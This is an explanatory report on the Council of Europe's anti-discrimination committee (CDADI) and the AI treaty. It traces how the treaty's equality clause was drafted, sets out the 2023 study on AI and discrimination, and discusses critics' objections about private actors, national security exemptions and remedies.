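# The Council of Europe's anti-discrimination committee (CDADI) and the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

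## The committees involved and CDADI's part in the 2020 feasibility study

The Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI) is where the member states of the Council of Europe prepare their common policy and standards on equality. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and larger, with 47 member states in 2020 and 46 since Russia's expulsion in 2022. On 17 May 2024 it adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty obliges its parties to respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination when AI systems are built and used. CDADI and several other bodies with a stake in equality took part in the work that led to the treaty, and their roles are easily confused.

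The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the Council of Europe's decisions and assigns tasks to its other committees. In September 2019 it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. CAHAI produced a feasibility study in December 2020 and finished its work a year later. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), began work in 2022 and negotiated the treaty.

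The Council of Europe's *About the Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI)* lists the grounds of discrimination that CDADI covers: "race", colour, language, religion, national or ethnic origin, nationality, sexual orientation, gender identity and expression, and sex characteristics. Sex, age and disability are not on the list. Another committee, the Gender Equality Commission (GEC), handles equality between women and men. The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI) is an independent body that monitors racism in the member states, whereas CDADI's members represent governments.

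### Direct, indirect and proxy discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. A recruitment program that marks applicants down for being women discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, if an employer promotes only staff with an unbroken record of full-time work, the rule is likely to exclude more women than men. Proxy discrimination arises when a system uses data that stand in for a protected characteristic. A lender's model with no data on ethnic origin may still reject most applicants from one minority because it relies on postcodes and the minority lives in a few of them.

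The postcode case is hard to classify legally. The rule looks neutral, which suggests indirect discrimination. But if postcodes correlate closely enough with ethnic origin, the model sorts people much as it would if it had data on their origin, which looks like direct discrimination. The classification can matter because the definition of indirect discrimination allows the lender to offer a justification.

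### CDADI's place in CAHAI

A committee's "input" to a document such as the feasibility study can mean that it attended meetings, commented on the draft, or prompted a change in the text. Only a change that can be traced to the committee's comments shows that it influenced the document.

CDADI came late to the process. It held its first plenary on 8 to 10 September 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report/List of Decisions* (2020). CAHAI's Policy Development Group, which drafted the study, first met to plan it on 21 and 22 September. The group divided the chapters among sub-groups and aimed to have a first version by mid-October.

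The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020) on the September meeting does not list CDADI or ECRI among the participants, and neither does its *Abridged Report* (2020) on the group's second meeting, on 15 and 16 October. Both reports list GEC, represented by Käthlin Sander, an Estonian official in charge of gender equality policy. The group was not hard for outsiders to join. Facebook and Telefónica had representatives there, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, reported that it was helping to draft chapters 3, 7 and 8. Chapter 3 covers risks, including discrimination, and chapter 7 covers the rights and duties that a legal framework might contain.

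CDADI had no recorded representative where the feasibility study was first drafted, but it was represented at the CAHAI plenary of 15 to 17 December 2020, which settled the final text. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the plenary lists three people for CDADI: Erik Adell Hellström, a desk officer for discrimination issues at Sweden's Ministry of Employment, and two members of the Council of Europe's staff. It lists no one for the Steering Committee on Human Rights, a more senior body in this field.

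CDADI's report of February 2021 describes Adell Hellström as its representative to CAHAI and its rapporteur on artificial intelligence, the member who follows the subject on the committee's behalf. He probably took on the role between CDADI's first plenary in September 2020 and mid-December, by which time he was attending for the committee. Even if he was appointed in September, he would have had little time to shape the draft. The drafting group planned to send it informally to the whole of CAHAI in the first week of November, with about seven days for remarks, and formally on 23 November.

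The Council of Europe report on the December plenary records remarks on the chapters by governments, professional associations, campaign groups and other Council of Europe bodies, but none by CDADI. CDADI may still have commented in writing, because CAHAI's secretariat had also gathered written comments in a separate compilation, and the plenary reviewed comments from "members, observers and participants" without always naming who had sent what. However, the report mentions no written submission from CDADI and attributes no change in the text to the committee.

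Sweden spoke several times in December, mostly to keep the study from favouring a binding treaty over other instruments. Nothing suggests that it made these remarks on CDADI's behalf. Sweden had its own delegation of three from the foreign ministry and its mission in Strasbourg, while Adell Hellström attended for CDADI.

### Discrimination in the feasibility study

CAHAI adopted the study unanimously on 17 December 2020. The Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* reports that more than 200 people attended the online session. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) discusses discrimination throughout, beginning in the introduction, and paragraphs 13 to 15 link it to features that, in CAHAI's view, set AI apart from other technologies.

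One is scale, because an AI system can analyse detailed data about people much faster than officials can, so a bias that might have affected one caseworker's files can affect a whole population. Even at one wrong result in a thousand, a system that handles five million people will get 5,000 of them wrong. CAHAI also placed proxy discrimination here. It observed that machine learning makes proxies more prominent, and that this may raise questions about where the line between direct and indirect discrimination lies, or whether the distinction is still adequate, but it did not answer them. Raising them was still significant in a study of whether new law was needed, because it meant that the existing categories might not fit.

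CAHAI was also concerned about opacity. Even developers may be unable to trace how a system reached a result, and many actors are involved over a system's life, so it can be hard to establish who is responsible for a discriminatory outcome. Paragraph 15 describes a feedback loop. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to choose whom to investigate for fraud, and the model picks people from one district too often. Inspectors will find more fraud there because they look there more. If the office retrains the model on those findings, it will pick people from that district even more often, and the new data will appear to confirm its choices.

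A later passage dealt with Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Protocol No. 12 to the Convention, which prohibit discrimination. In it, CAHAI listed how bias can enter an AI system. Training data may be inaccurate or unrepresentative. Developers may build their own stereotypes into the algorithm or its optimisation function, the quantity the system tries to maximise. A sound system may also pick up bias from the setting in which it operates, or its users may apply it in a biased way. CAHAI linked the risk to the makeup of the AI workforce, citing figures from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, that in 2019 women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

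CAHAI also argued that such bias easily stays hidden without transparency or audits, and pointed to the low number of complaints that equality bodies and courts had received. An equality body is a national public institution that promotes equality and helps victims of discrimination. The complaint figures alone are weak evidence, since few complaints could also mean few cases. The reasoning behind them is stronger, because a rejected applicant who does not know that a model made the decision, or what data it used, has little basis for a complaint. CAHAI also noted that organisations can use AI to detect biased decisions by both people and machines.

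Chapter 7 dealt with what this should mean in terms of rights and duties. The drafting group had agreed on the direction in September. Participants argued that many treaties already contained the right to non-discrimination, but that it needed to be "contextualised to AI", where they understood it as a right not to be subject to bias in the make-up of a system. They tied this right to procedure because, if operators have no duty to document and record what a system does, a person cannot show that it discriminated, and the substantive right gives little protection. The Council of Europe report on the September meeting also records the view that governments must ensure that private actors respect human rights, and must provide an effective remedy to anyone who claims to be a victim.

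In October the group argued over the word "discrimination". Some delegates pointed out that AI systems always discriminate in the sense of drawing distinctions, as a spam filter does. According to the Council of Europe report, the group agreed that the text should therefore refer to "unjust or illegal discrimination". Others wanted a duty of care to prevent bias. The agreed wording raised the question of what makes a distinction unjust, and in December Russia asked for common definitions of "unjust bias" and "unjust discrimination". A footnote in the adopted study equates unjust bias with a violation of the right to equality and non-discrimination in a specific application of AI. This definition relies on existing law, so hard cases depend on how that law is interpreted.

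### Whose changes reached the text

Judging by the December record, ECRI has the best claim to have influenced the text. It asked for minor changes to chapter 4, on the Council of Europe's earlier work. More importantly, the Council of Europe report lists discrimination, with ECRI's name beside it, among the points on which CAHAI revised chapter 7 "upon a common agreement". The report does not give ECRI's wording, so the size of the change is uncertain, but CAHAI did act on ECRI's request about discrimination. Like CDADI, ECRI had been absent from both drafting meetings, so its success shows that a committee could still obtain changes at the December plenary if it asked for them.

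ECRI may also have influenced CAHAI through an earlier study, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, which it commissioned in 2018 from Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a Dutch law professor. CAHAI cited the study in paragraph 13 of the feasibility study for its point about proxy discrimination. CDADI can't be credited with the ECRI study, which appeared two years before CDADI's first plenary. The citation also doesn't prove that CAHAI took the idea from ECRI's study, since the same footnote cites work by another scholar, Sandra Wachter.

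Ireland made the most specific request of the meeting. It wanted the list of discrimination grounds to be as full as possible and to name LGBTQI+ people, disability and religion. It also asked for references to proxy discrimination and to intersectional discrimination, which affects people through a combination of characteristics, such as being both a woman and Roma. Paragraph 28 of the adopted study refers to discrimination "based on proxies or intersectional" grounds, which closely fits Ireland's request. However, the secretariat did not record who supplied the phrase, and it may already have been in the draft, since Ireland also had a member in the drafting group.

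CAHAI's Gender Equality Rapporteur, Jana Novohradska, welcomed the gender perspective in the text but noted a lack of gender data. She was not speaking for CDADI, which appointed its own gender rapporteur, Patrícia São João of Portugal, only in February 2021. GEC had two people at the December meeting, but no remark is recorded under its name or CDADI's.

### CDADI turns to AI in 2021

CDADI's plenary discussed the study after CAHAI had adopted it. At CDADI's second meeting, on 2 to 4 February 2021, Adell Hellström gave an overview of work on AI and equality, and the committee took note of the study. In committee language, "took note" means only that members received a document, not that they approved it or contributed to it.

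CDADI's understanding of the study differed slightly from what CAHAI had agreed. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2021), the report on the February session, describes the study as proposing a binding framework instrument with non-binding instruments for particular sectors. After objections from the Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Israel, CAHAI had agreed only that a legal framework "could include" a binding instrument.

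CDADI's delegations then thought that the committee should contribute to drafting the binding framework and consider a specific instrument of its own on AI, equality and discrimination. They suggested training to help officials understand AI, and proposed that CDADI and CAHAI "continue" to work closely together, which implies some earlier contact. These were views and suggestions rather than decisions. The Council of Europe report opens with the two decisions CDADI took at the meeting, on the Covid-19 pandemic and on the integration of migrants and minorities. AI appears further down, as an exchange of views and among members' suggestions for the committee's priorities from 2022 to 2025.

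By CDADI's third meeting, on 15 to 17 June 2021, the idea of a separate instrument had moved ahead of the treaty. The committee heard from Zuiderveen Borgesius, the European Network Against Racism (a federation of campaign groups) and Equinet (the European network of equality bodies). It took note of his 2018 study and of an Equinet report on the role of equality bodies in regulating AI. CAHAI had cited his study six months earlier, which is another reason to doubt that CAHAI got the reference from CDADI.

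Adell Hellström then set out a plan for CDADI to begin with a study to identify the scope and content of a possible non-binding instrument on AI, equality and discrimination. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2021) records further support for this and a suggestion to work with GEC. The partnership made sense because discrimination on grounds of sex lay outside CDADI's mandate. It led to a joint study in 2023 and later to work on a joint recommendation. On the binding treaty, the June report records only that the rapporteur informed members of CAHAI's conclusions, and it mentions no proposal for the treaty's wording.

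That year the Committee of Ministers also sent CDADI, CAHAI and the Steering Committee on Human Rights a recommendation on preventing discrimination caused by AI, "for information and possible comments". The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, had adopted it in 2020. The ministers' reply of 22 September 2021, the Council of Europe's *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2021), does not indicate whether CDADI sent any comments.

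In a cautious answer, the ministers shared the Assembly's concerns, recalled that the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter already bind member states to equality, and added that AI can also help to detect human bias. They promised to "bear in mind" in future work how seriously AI could affect equality. They were firmer about the treaty. At a meeting in Hamburg in May 2021, they had given priority to CAHAI's work and asked their deputies to focus on a possible binding instrument with general common principles, with further instruments for particular sectors. Negotiations were to start by May 2022. That approach favoured a short statement on equality in the treaty, with the detail set out elsewhere, which suited CDADI's plan for an instrument of its own.

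CAHAI's Legal Framework Group was responsible for further developing the rights and duties in chapter 7. In December 2021 CAHAI ended its mandate with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework, and the negotiations passed to CAI.

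## What the treaty requires on equality and how its wording was reached

Article 10 is the equality clause that CAI negotiated. Its first paragraph requires each party, meaning a state or the European Union once bound by the treaty, to take measures so that AI activities respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination. In the second paragraph, each party promises measures to overcome inequalities. The best guide to what the drafters meant is the explanatory report, a commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a court could read Article 10 differently.

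### Paragraph 1: respect for equality under existing law

Each party must "adopt or maintain measures with a view to ensuring" that activities in the lifecycle of an AI system respect equality, including gender equality, and the ban on discrimination. The standard for both is "applicable international and domestic law". The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection to a system's retirement, so the measures have to cover both the team that picks the training data and the office that uses the finished product.

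"Adopt or maintain" lets a party make new rules or rely on existing ones. The drafters thought that either could be enough, and gave non-discrimination law as an example of general legislation that could apply to AI. Guidance, administrative practice and case law can also count. But a party can't assume that its existing law is enough. The drafters expected each party to start by assessing the risks, and in their commentary on Article 4, the general duty to protect human rights, they wrote that existing frameworks should be "sufficient and effective" for AI. A state would struggle to meet that standard if its equality act were useless against an opaque scoring system.

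The phrase "with a view to ensuring" in Article 10 is looser than the next article's wording on privacy, which requires measures "to ensure" protection. Measures under Article 10 need only aim at equality, so one discriminatory system probably doesn't put a state in breach of the article, although it may well break the law the article refers to.

That law determines what paragraph 1 requires. The main sources listed in the Council of Europe commentary include, at the global level, the two United Nations covenants on human rights and the conventions on racial discrimination, women, children and disability. At the regional level, they include Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Protocol No. 12, the European Social Charter, the EU's equality directives and the American Convention on Human Rights. Only the sources that apply to a given party count, so paragraph 1 requires more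 of some parties than of others. For example, Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of another Convention right, whereas Protocol No. 12 covers any right set out in law. *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023) reports that only 20 of the 46 states in the Convention system had ratified the protocol.

The drafters wrote that references to domestic law apply only where it protects people better than international law does. They were trying to prevent states with weak equality legislation from using those references as a loophole.

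Article 10 places a new binding duty on each party to see that its existing equality law works for AI. It doesn't create a new individual right. The drafters stated that no provision of the treaty was meant to create "new human rights or human rights obligations".

### How bias gets in

The drafters also listed ways bias can enter an AI system. Their list largely matches the one in the 2020 feasibility study, from developers' stereotypes to biased use, but it adds automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment. Automation bias can weaken any safeguard that relies on a human checking the result, because a caseworker who approves every score won't catch a discriminatory one.

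They distinguished "technical bias", which machine learning adds even when the data did not contain it, from "social bias", a failure to account for past or present inequality in society. A hiring model that accurately reproduces a company's record of promoting men has a social bias, which more accurate data would not remove.

The commentary gives less detail on what a party must do in response. Parties have to "consider" regulatory, technical or other solutions, which leaves them free to reject any particular one. The commentary also does not mention proxy discrimination by name, although CAHAI had singled it out in 2020 as a possible problem for existing law.

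### Paragraph 2: measures to overcome inequalities

In paragraph 2, each party "undertakes to adopt or maintain measures" whose aim is to overcome inequalities and bring about "fair, just and equitable outcomes". "Undertakes" is a legally binding promise. It is stronger than the wording of Article 13 on innovation, where each party "is called upon" to enable controlled testing of AI. The Council of Europe's 1998 convention on national minorities uses the same verb for states' duty to promote full and effective equality for members of minorities.

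The drafters explained that a party should address structural and historical inequalities as well as forbid less favourable treatment. Where appropriate, it should also listen to the people affected. This goes further than the usual prohibition of discrimination, which applies once someone has been treated worse.

However, the measures must be "in line with" the party's existing human rights obligations and, according to the commentary, taken "to the extent permitted" by them. This limit matters most for positive action, meaning special support for a disadvantaged group, because legal systems differ on how far it may go. EU law, for instance, permits some preferences for under-represented groups but not strict quotas that favour them automatically. The drafters said they chose flexible wording because of such differences. A party also decides which measures to take and, as in paragraph 1,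 may rely on those it already has.

### Articles 17 and 18

Article 17 also prohibits discrimination, but it covers how parties carry out the treaty, while Article 10 covers AI activities themselves. If a state set up a complaints procedure for AI decisions and barred members of one religion from using it, Article 17 would apply even if the AI system treated everyone equally. The article prohibits discrimination on "any ground", and the drafters gave "discrimination" the meaning it has in the international law binding each party.

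Article 18 requires parties to "take due account" of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of persons with disabilities and of children, but does not specify what they must do after considering them. The drafters included a reference to domestic law to cover any party that has not ratified the United Nations conventions on children or on disability. They added that no party may use its domestic law as an excuse for not meeting the obligation.

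### An example: scoring jobseekers by postcode

Suppose a public employment service scores jobseekers from 0 to 100 on their chance of finding work within six months, and offers coaching to those who score at least 50. The model has no data on ethnic origin, but it deducts ten points for postcodes in one district where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Two jobseekers have the same qualifications and work history, but only one lives in that district. That jobseeker scores 45 and gets no coaching, while the other scores 55 and gets it.

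Under paragraph 1, the state's existing discrimination law applies. The second jobseeker could argue that the deduction puts the minority at a disadvantage. The service might reply that it has few coaches and wants them to help people who are likely to find work. A court would then decide whether that aim is legitimate and whether the deduction is a proportionate way to pursue it.

If the state's law already allows such a claim and jobseekers can use it in practice, the state may have done what paragraph 1 requires. But if jobseekers have no way to learn that their postcode counted, the state has good reason to do more, for instance by making the service compare scores across ethnic groups before it uses the model. Deleting the postcode might not help because, as Bartoletti and Xenidis point out, commuting time can reveal much the same information.

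Suppose the deduction is accurate, because employers have long turned away applicants from the district and its residents do take longer to find work. A court might then accept the service's justification. Paragraph 2 would still matter, because an accurate score would steer help away from people held back by past discrimination. The state could tell the service to ignore the deduction when it allocates coaching, or to reserve places for the district, and the state should seek residents' views where appropriate. But the jobseeker could not use paragraph 2 to demand a coaching place, because the state chooses which measures to take.

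### How the wording changed

Three drafts show how CAI arrived at this text. CAI's chair prepared the first, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in July with help from the secretariat. The Council of Europe (2023) published the second on 18 December, after CAI's second reading. The third, the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), went to the Parliamentary Assembly in March. The equality clause was Article 9 in the first two drafts and became Article 10 in the third.

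| | July 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: duty | "take the necessary measures" | "adopt or maintain measures" | Same as December |
| Paragraph 1: standard | "the principle of equality" | Equality "as provided under applicable international and domestic law" | Same as December |
| Paragraph 2: duty | "is called upon to adopt special measures or policies" | "undertakes to adopt measures" | "undertakes to adopt or maintain measures" |
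| Paragraph 2: aim | "eliminating inequalities" and "equal outcomes" | "overcoming inequalities" and "equitable outcomes" | Same as December |
| Article 17: grounds | A long list, including combinations | "any ground", without a list | Same as December |

Paragraph 1 became weaker between July and December. It no longer required parties to take the "necessary" measures, and it replaced the general principle of equality with a reference to what existing law provides.

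Paragraph 2 became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. July's invitation became a binding commitment in December, which is the biggest gain for equality in the drafting history. At the same time, and perhaps in exchange, CAI dropped the words "special measures", a standard term for positive action, and softened the aim from eliminating inequalities to overcoming them. In March it let parties rely on existing measures here too. It also limited the commitment to measures "in relation to activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, so that nobody could read it as a general duty to make society more equal.

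Article 17 lost the most detail. The July draft named sexual orientation, gender identity, age, state of health and disability, among other grounds, and also covered discrimination "based on a combination" of them. This would have given Ireland much of what it had asked for in December 2020. The article did not have the asterisk that marked proposals CAI had yet to discuss, so the committee had provisionally agreed to it, but five months later the list had been removed.

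Dropping the list of protected grounds from the treaty may make little legal difference in Europe, since human rights treaties usually have open-ended lists and courts have extended them. But protected grounds vary between international regimes, as the drafters acknowledged, and a list would have given all parties a common reference point.

The preamble also became milder. The July and December drafts contained a bracketed expression of "deep concern" that discrimination in digital contexts prevents women and members of other groups from fully enjoying their rights. By March the text referred instead to "risks of discrimination" and their "potential effect" on inequalities. It no longer included a bracketed reference to the rights of "discriminated groups", but it now mentioned the United Nations disability convention.

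The treaty adopted in May 2024 kept the substance of the March wording of the equality clause. The drafts don't record who asked for which change. The negotiators included the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-European states with their own approaches to equality law, which fits the drafters' explanation that they needed flexibility.

### The 2023 study for GEC and CDADI

While CAI was negotiating the treaty, GEC and CDADI had their own study under way. The Committee of Ministers had instructed them to contribute to the work on a legal framework, to study AI's effects on equality and, depending on the results, possibly to develop a specific instrument in close cooperation with CAI. They commissioned the study from Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the technology company Wipro, and Raphaële Xenidis, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris. It appeared in August 2023.

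Bartoletti and Xenidis found that existing discrimination law applies to algorithms but fits them badly. One difficulty is distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination. They doubted that algorithmic discrimination should be treated as indirect by default, as most scholars treat it because developers rarely feed protected characteristics into a model. They thought that a model that consistently disadvantages a whole group, whatever criterion it uses, may be a case of direct discrimination. The distinction matters more under EU law, which in principle allows no justification for direct discrimination, than under the European Convention, where a state can try to justify either kind.

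Proof is a bigger obstacle in practice. A claimant normally has to present enough evidence to suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the other side. If a bank refuses credit to a person with a disability based on a model's output, the applicant sees only that refusal. The pattern that would suggest discrimination is in the bank's data about other applicants. Even if the case gets to court, judges may have to decide whether a developer struck a fair balance between accuracy and competing statistical definitions of fairness. It may also be unclear whether the company that built the system or the one that used it is liable.

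The third difficulty concerns protected grounds. Algorithms can sort people into groups that no equality law mentions, such as users of a particular web browser, whom a shop might charge more because they are less attentive to prices. Article 14 of the Convention is broader than the EU directives here because its list of grounds ends with "other status". The European Court of Human Rights has accepted place of residence as such a status, which might let the jobseeker challenge the postcode deduction without first proving a link to ethnic origin. Protection against intersectional discrimination is less certain. According to the paper, the Court dealt with it implicitly in one case, *B.S. v. Spain*, but failed to recognise it in others.

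Their most ambitious proposal was a presumption of algorithmic bias. A court would presume that an algorithm was biased if the organisation using it had not taken preventive steps, such as an audit, a certificate or an equality impact assessment. The organisation would then have to show that it complied with discrimination law. In the jobseeker's case, the employment service would have to produce the data. Bartoletti and Xenidis argued that bias is foreseeable when nobody guards against it, so failing to take precautions resembles negligence. The presumption would cover only bias, because a biased system does not always discriminate.

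They also recommended that states:

- make assessments of discrimination risk and equality impact mandatory;
- consider obliging users of AI systems to publish statistics on how these affect protected groups;
- empower equality bodies to investigate algorithms;
- clarify that Article 14 covers proxy and intersectional discrimination;
- use positive action more widely, including to bring more women and minorities into the AI workforce.

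Little of this is in the treaty's provisions on equality. The closest match is Article 10(2), which is in the spirit of the call for positive action. It goes beyond the position the authors described, in which the Council of Europe encouraged positive action but did not require it. The treaty has no presumption of bias, no rule on the burden of proof, no duty to publish statistics by group and no provision on the workforce. It has a general duty to assess risks, but no separate equality assessment. Neither Article 10 nor Article 17 mentions proxies or combined grounds.

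The dates also make it less likely that the study was the source of paragraph 2, because CAI's chair had put a version of the paragraph in the July draft, a month before the study appeared. This isn't conclusive, since research for the study was already under way in July 2022 and an early version could have reached CAI. The study also took ideas from CAI, whose draft it cites with approval for its attention to vulnerability. CAI moved away from the study's position on combined grounds after the study was published. Its July text included wording on them, which it had removed by December.

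Bartoletti and Xenidis mainly wanted their study to help prepare a separate, non-binding Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers, rather than to change the treaty. The Recommendation would add detail to the treaty's general principles on equality.

### CDADI's part in the negotiations

CDADI thus had a formal mandate to contribute, which it had lacked when CAHAI drafted the feasibility study. It is harder to show how CDADI used that mandate. The Council of Europe commentary notes that "relevant Council of Europe bodies and committees" took part in the negotiations, along with 68 representatives of civil society and industry, but doesn't name the committees. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* has an index of meetings from April 2022 with lists of participants and decisions, though attendance alone would not show that CDADI influenced the text.

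Neither the three drafts nor the commentary attributes any wording to CDADI. The only writers of the equality clause identified in the drafts are CAI's chair and secretariat, who wrote the July version. The commentary lists the legal and policy instruments that the negotiators took into account. The list includes the Parliamentary Assembly's 2020 texts on preventing discrimination caused by AI, but not the study for GEC and CDADI. Since the list covers official instruments rather than expert studies, the omission is only weak evidence that the negotiators ignored the study.

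CDADI's clearer achievement was outside the treaty. It adopted the study in 2023, and the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a joint expert committee under CDADI and GEC, mandated to draft the Recommendation by 2025. The treaty allowed for this, as its preamble foresees "further instruments to address specific issues".

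## Critics' objections on who is bound and how the rules are enforced

Critics of the treaty have objected that its equality clause may not reach the companies that use AI and that nobody may be able to enforce it. Either problem would leave the clause with little effect. Critics have also objected to the treaty's exclusions for national security and defence, and to the general wording of its duties.

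### Private companies

Article 3 sets separate rules for public and private uses of AI (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must apply the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which include Article 10, to companies as well, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change the declaration at any time.

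The Council of Europe commentary defines the public category broadly enough to include a firm that runs a public service under contract. It also defines the "other appropriate measures" for companies broadly, so they need not include new legislation, and voluntary measures can count.

Equinet (2024), which represents 48 equality bodies in 38 European states, objected on 15 March 2024, the day after CAI finished negotiating. It regretted that "critical elements" which CAHAI had agreed and the Committee of Ministers had approved were missing from the final text. Its argument about companies runs roughly as follows:

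1. National and EU law already forbid companies to discriminate.
2. CAHAI had agreed that the treaty should make companies' AI activities fully consistent with human rights.
3. The final text lets a party settle for less.
4. The treaty therefore falls short of existing law, which calls its added value into question.

Equinet may have overstated the standing of CAHAI's work. According to the commentary, the Committee of Ministers only "took note" of CAHAI's final paper before telling CAI to negotiate.

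But others shared Equinet's view of the result. The Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the draft treaty but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, quotes this opinion in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* and warns of a potentially significant loophole. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) reviewed the available negotiating documents and concluded that the drafters had lowered the level of protection, notably by regulating private actors only indirectly. The public record doesn't show which states wanted this because, as Stoyanova notes, the drafting group met in confidence and the published plenary documents leave out states' positions.

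Suppose a private retailer uses a hiring tool to screen 100 women and 100 men with similar qualifications. The tool selects 50 of the men for interview but only 30 of the women. The retailer operates in a state that has opted for "other appropriate measures", in this case a voluntary code for recruiters, which the retailer has not signed. A woman the tool rejected receives a standard email.

She can still sue if the state has an effective ban on sex discrimination at work, but evidence is hard to get because only the retailer has the figures. If the state had applied Chapters II to VI to companies, it would have had to adopt measures requiring the retailer to document relevant information about the tool and, where appropriate, share it with her. The looser regime does not require the state to go that far. The full treaty would apply if a ministry had rejected her with the same software, or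 if a recruitment firm had done so on the ministry's behalf.

The looser regime still binds states in some ways. The drafters wrote that addressing risks means more than acknowledging them, so a state whose only measure is a code that few employers sign might be in breach. The state must also report to the other parties on what it has done about companies, and it can't use the regime to reduce its other international obligations. The drafters expected states that choose this regime to develop their approach over time. In the EU, where equality directives already cover private employers, the woman would have a claim under either regime.

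The objection is therefore strongest for states with weak rules on private employers. The treaty could have added the most in those states, but they may choose the least demanding regime.

### National security and defence

Article 3 also provides that a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

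Equinet wanted the treaty to follow Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention. Any exception for national security would then have had to be provided for by law, respect the essence of the rights at stake, and be necessary and proportionate.

The difference matters for ethnic and religious minorities whom security services may single out. People rarely learn that a security system has flagged them, so they depend on rules that make authorities keep records, hear complaints and accept outside supervision. A party may decline to apply the treaty's versions of those rules to national security, where people have few other ways to discover discrimination.

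In the treaty's defence, the conditions that Equinet wanted largely apply anyway, because the European Convention on Human Rights and other treaties also cover national security. The commentary lists almost the same conditions. Under the commentary, the exclusion is also narrow. The treaty still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when the authorities use them for other purposes.

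A model that scores airline passengers might flag members of one religious minority five times as often as everyone else. If border police use it to look for drug smugglers, the treaty applies, including its rules on documentation, complaints and oversight, but if the security service uses it to look for terrorists, the state does not have to apply the treaty. In both cases, a passenger in Europe may be able to invoke Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights together with the right to private life.

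Under Equinet's approach, however, the treaty's duties would apply to the security service by default, and the state would have to justify each exception. Article 3 requires no such justification, so the passenger has to rely on other law, perhaps without the records that would help to prove a case. The conditions in the commentary don't change this, since they restate other obligations and the commentary is not binding.

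The defence exclusion is broader, but CAI had less choice about it. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. They pointed out that international law still covers military AI. Even so, this treaty does not protect a civilian whom an army's model singles out at a checkpoint because of ethnic origin.

### Remedies and oversight

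Article 14 requires each party to have measures that ensure "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations resulting from AI activities. Each party must ensure that information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented, provided to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", made available to affected people. The information must be sufficient for affected people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. They must also have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

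Article 15 requires procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. Parties must also seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. This second requirement would cover a chatbot that interviews job applicants, but probably not a tool that ranks their CVs, because the applicants never interact with it.

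Article 26 requires each party to establish or designate one or more effective oversight mechanisms. These mechanisms must be independent and impartial, and have the powers, expertise and resources they need.

In April 2023, when this part of the treaty was still in draft, two networks of public bodies, ENNHRI and Equinet, called for stronger safeguards in their *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. They spoke for more than 60 bodies in over 40 states. ENNHRI is the European network of national human rights institutions, which protect and promote human rights in their own countries. The networks argued that the draft's safeguards were insufficient because it did not guarantee supervisors the powers to investigate, decide complaints and impose penalties. They said supervisors can't secure compliance or redress without those powers.

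| Request in April 2023 | Result in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Independent national supervisors with adequate resources | Included in Article 26 |
| Powers to investigate, intervene, decide individual complaints and, as appropriate, impose administrative sanctions | "Necessary powers", without a list; a separate right to complain to competent authorities |
| Access to all necessary information, including source code | Documentation for bodies "authorised to access" it; no mention of source code |
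| A duty to inform and consult existing equality and human rights bodies about risks | Cooperation with existing human rights structures "where practicable" |
| A Committee of the Parties with power to monitor and report on compliance | A Conference of the Parties, which receives states' reports and can make recommendations |
| A standing group of outside experts and affected people to advise it | Cooperation with stakeholders, with public hearings "where appropriate" |

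The draft the networks commented on already required independence, so that requirement did not come from their comments. They did not get the detailed powers they asked for. One party could designate its equality body under Article 26 and let it fine employers, while another could designate an office that can only request information and publish reports, and argue that this is all the office's task requires.

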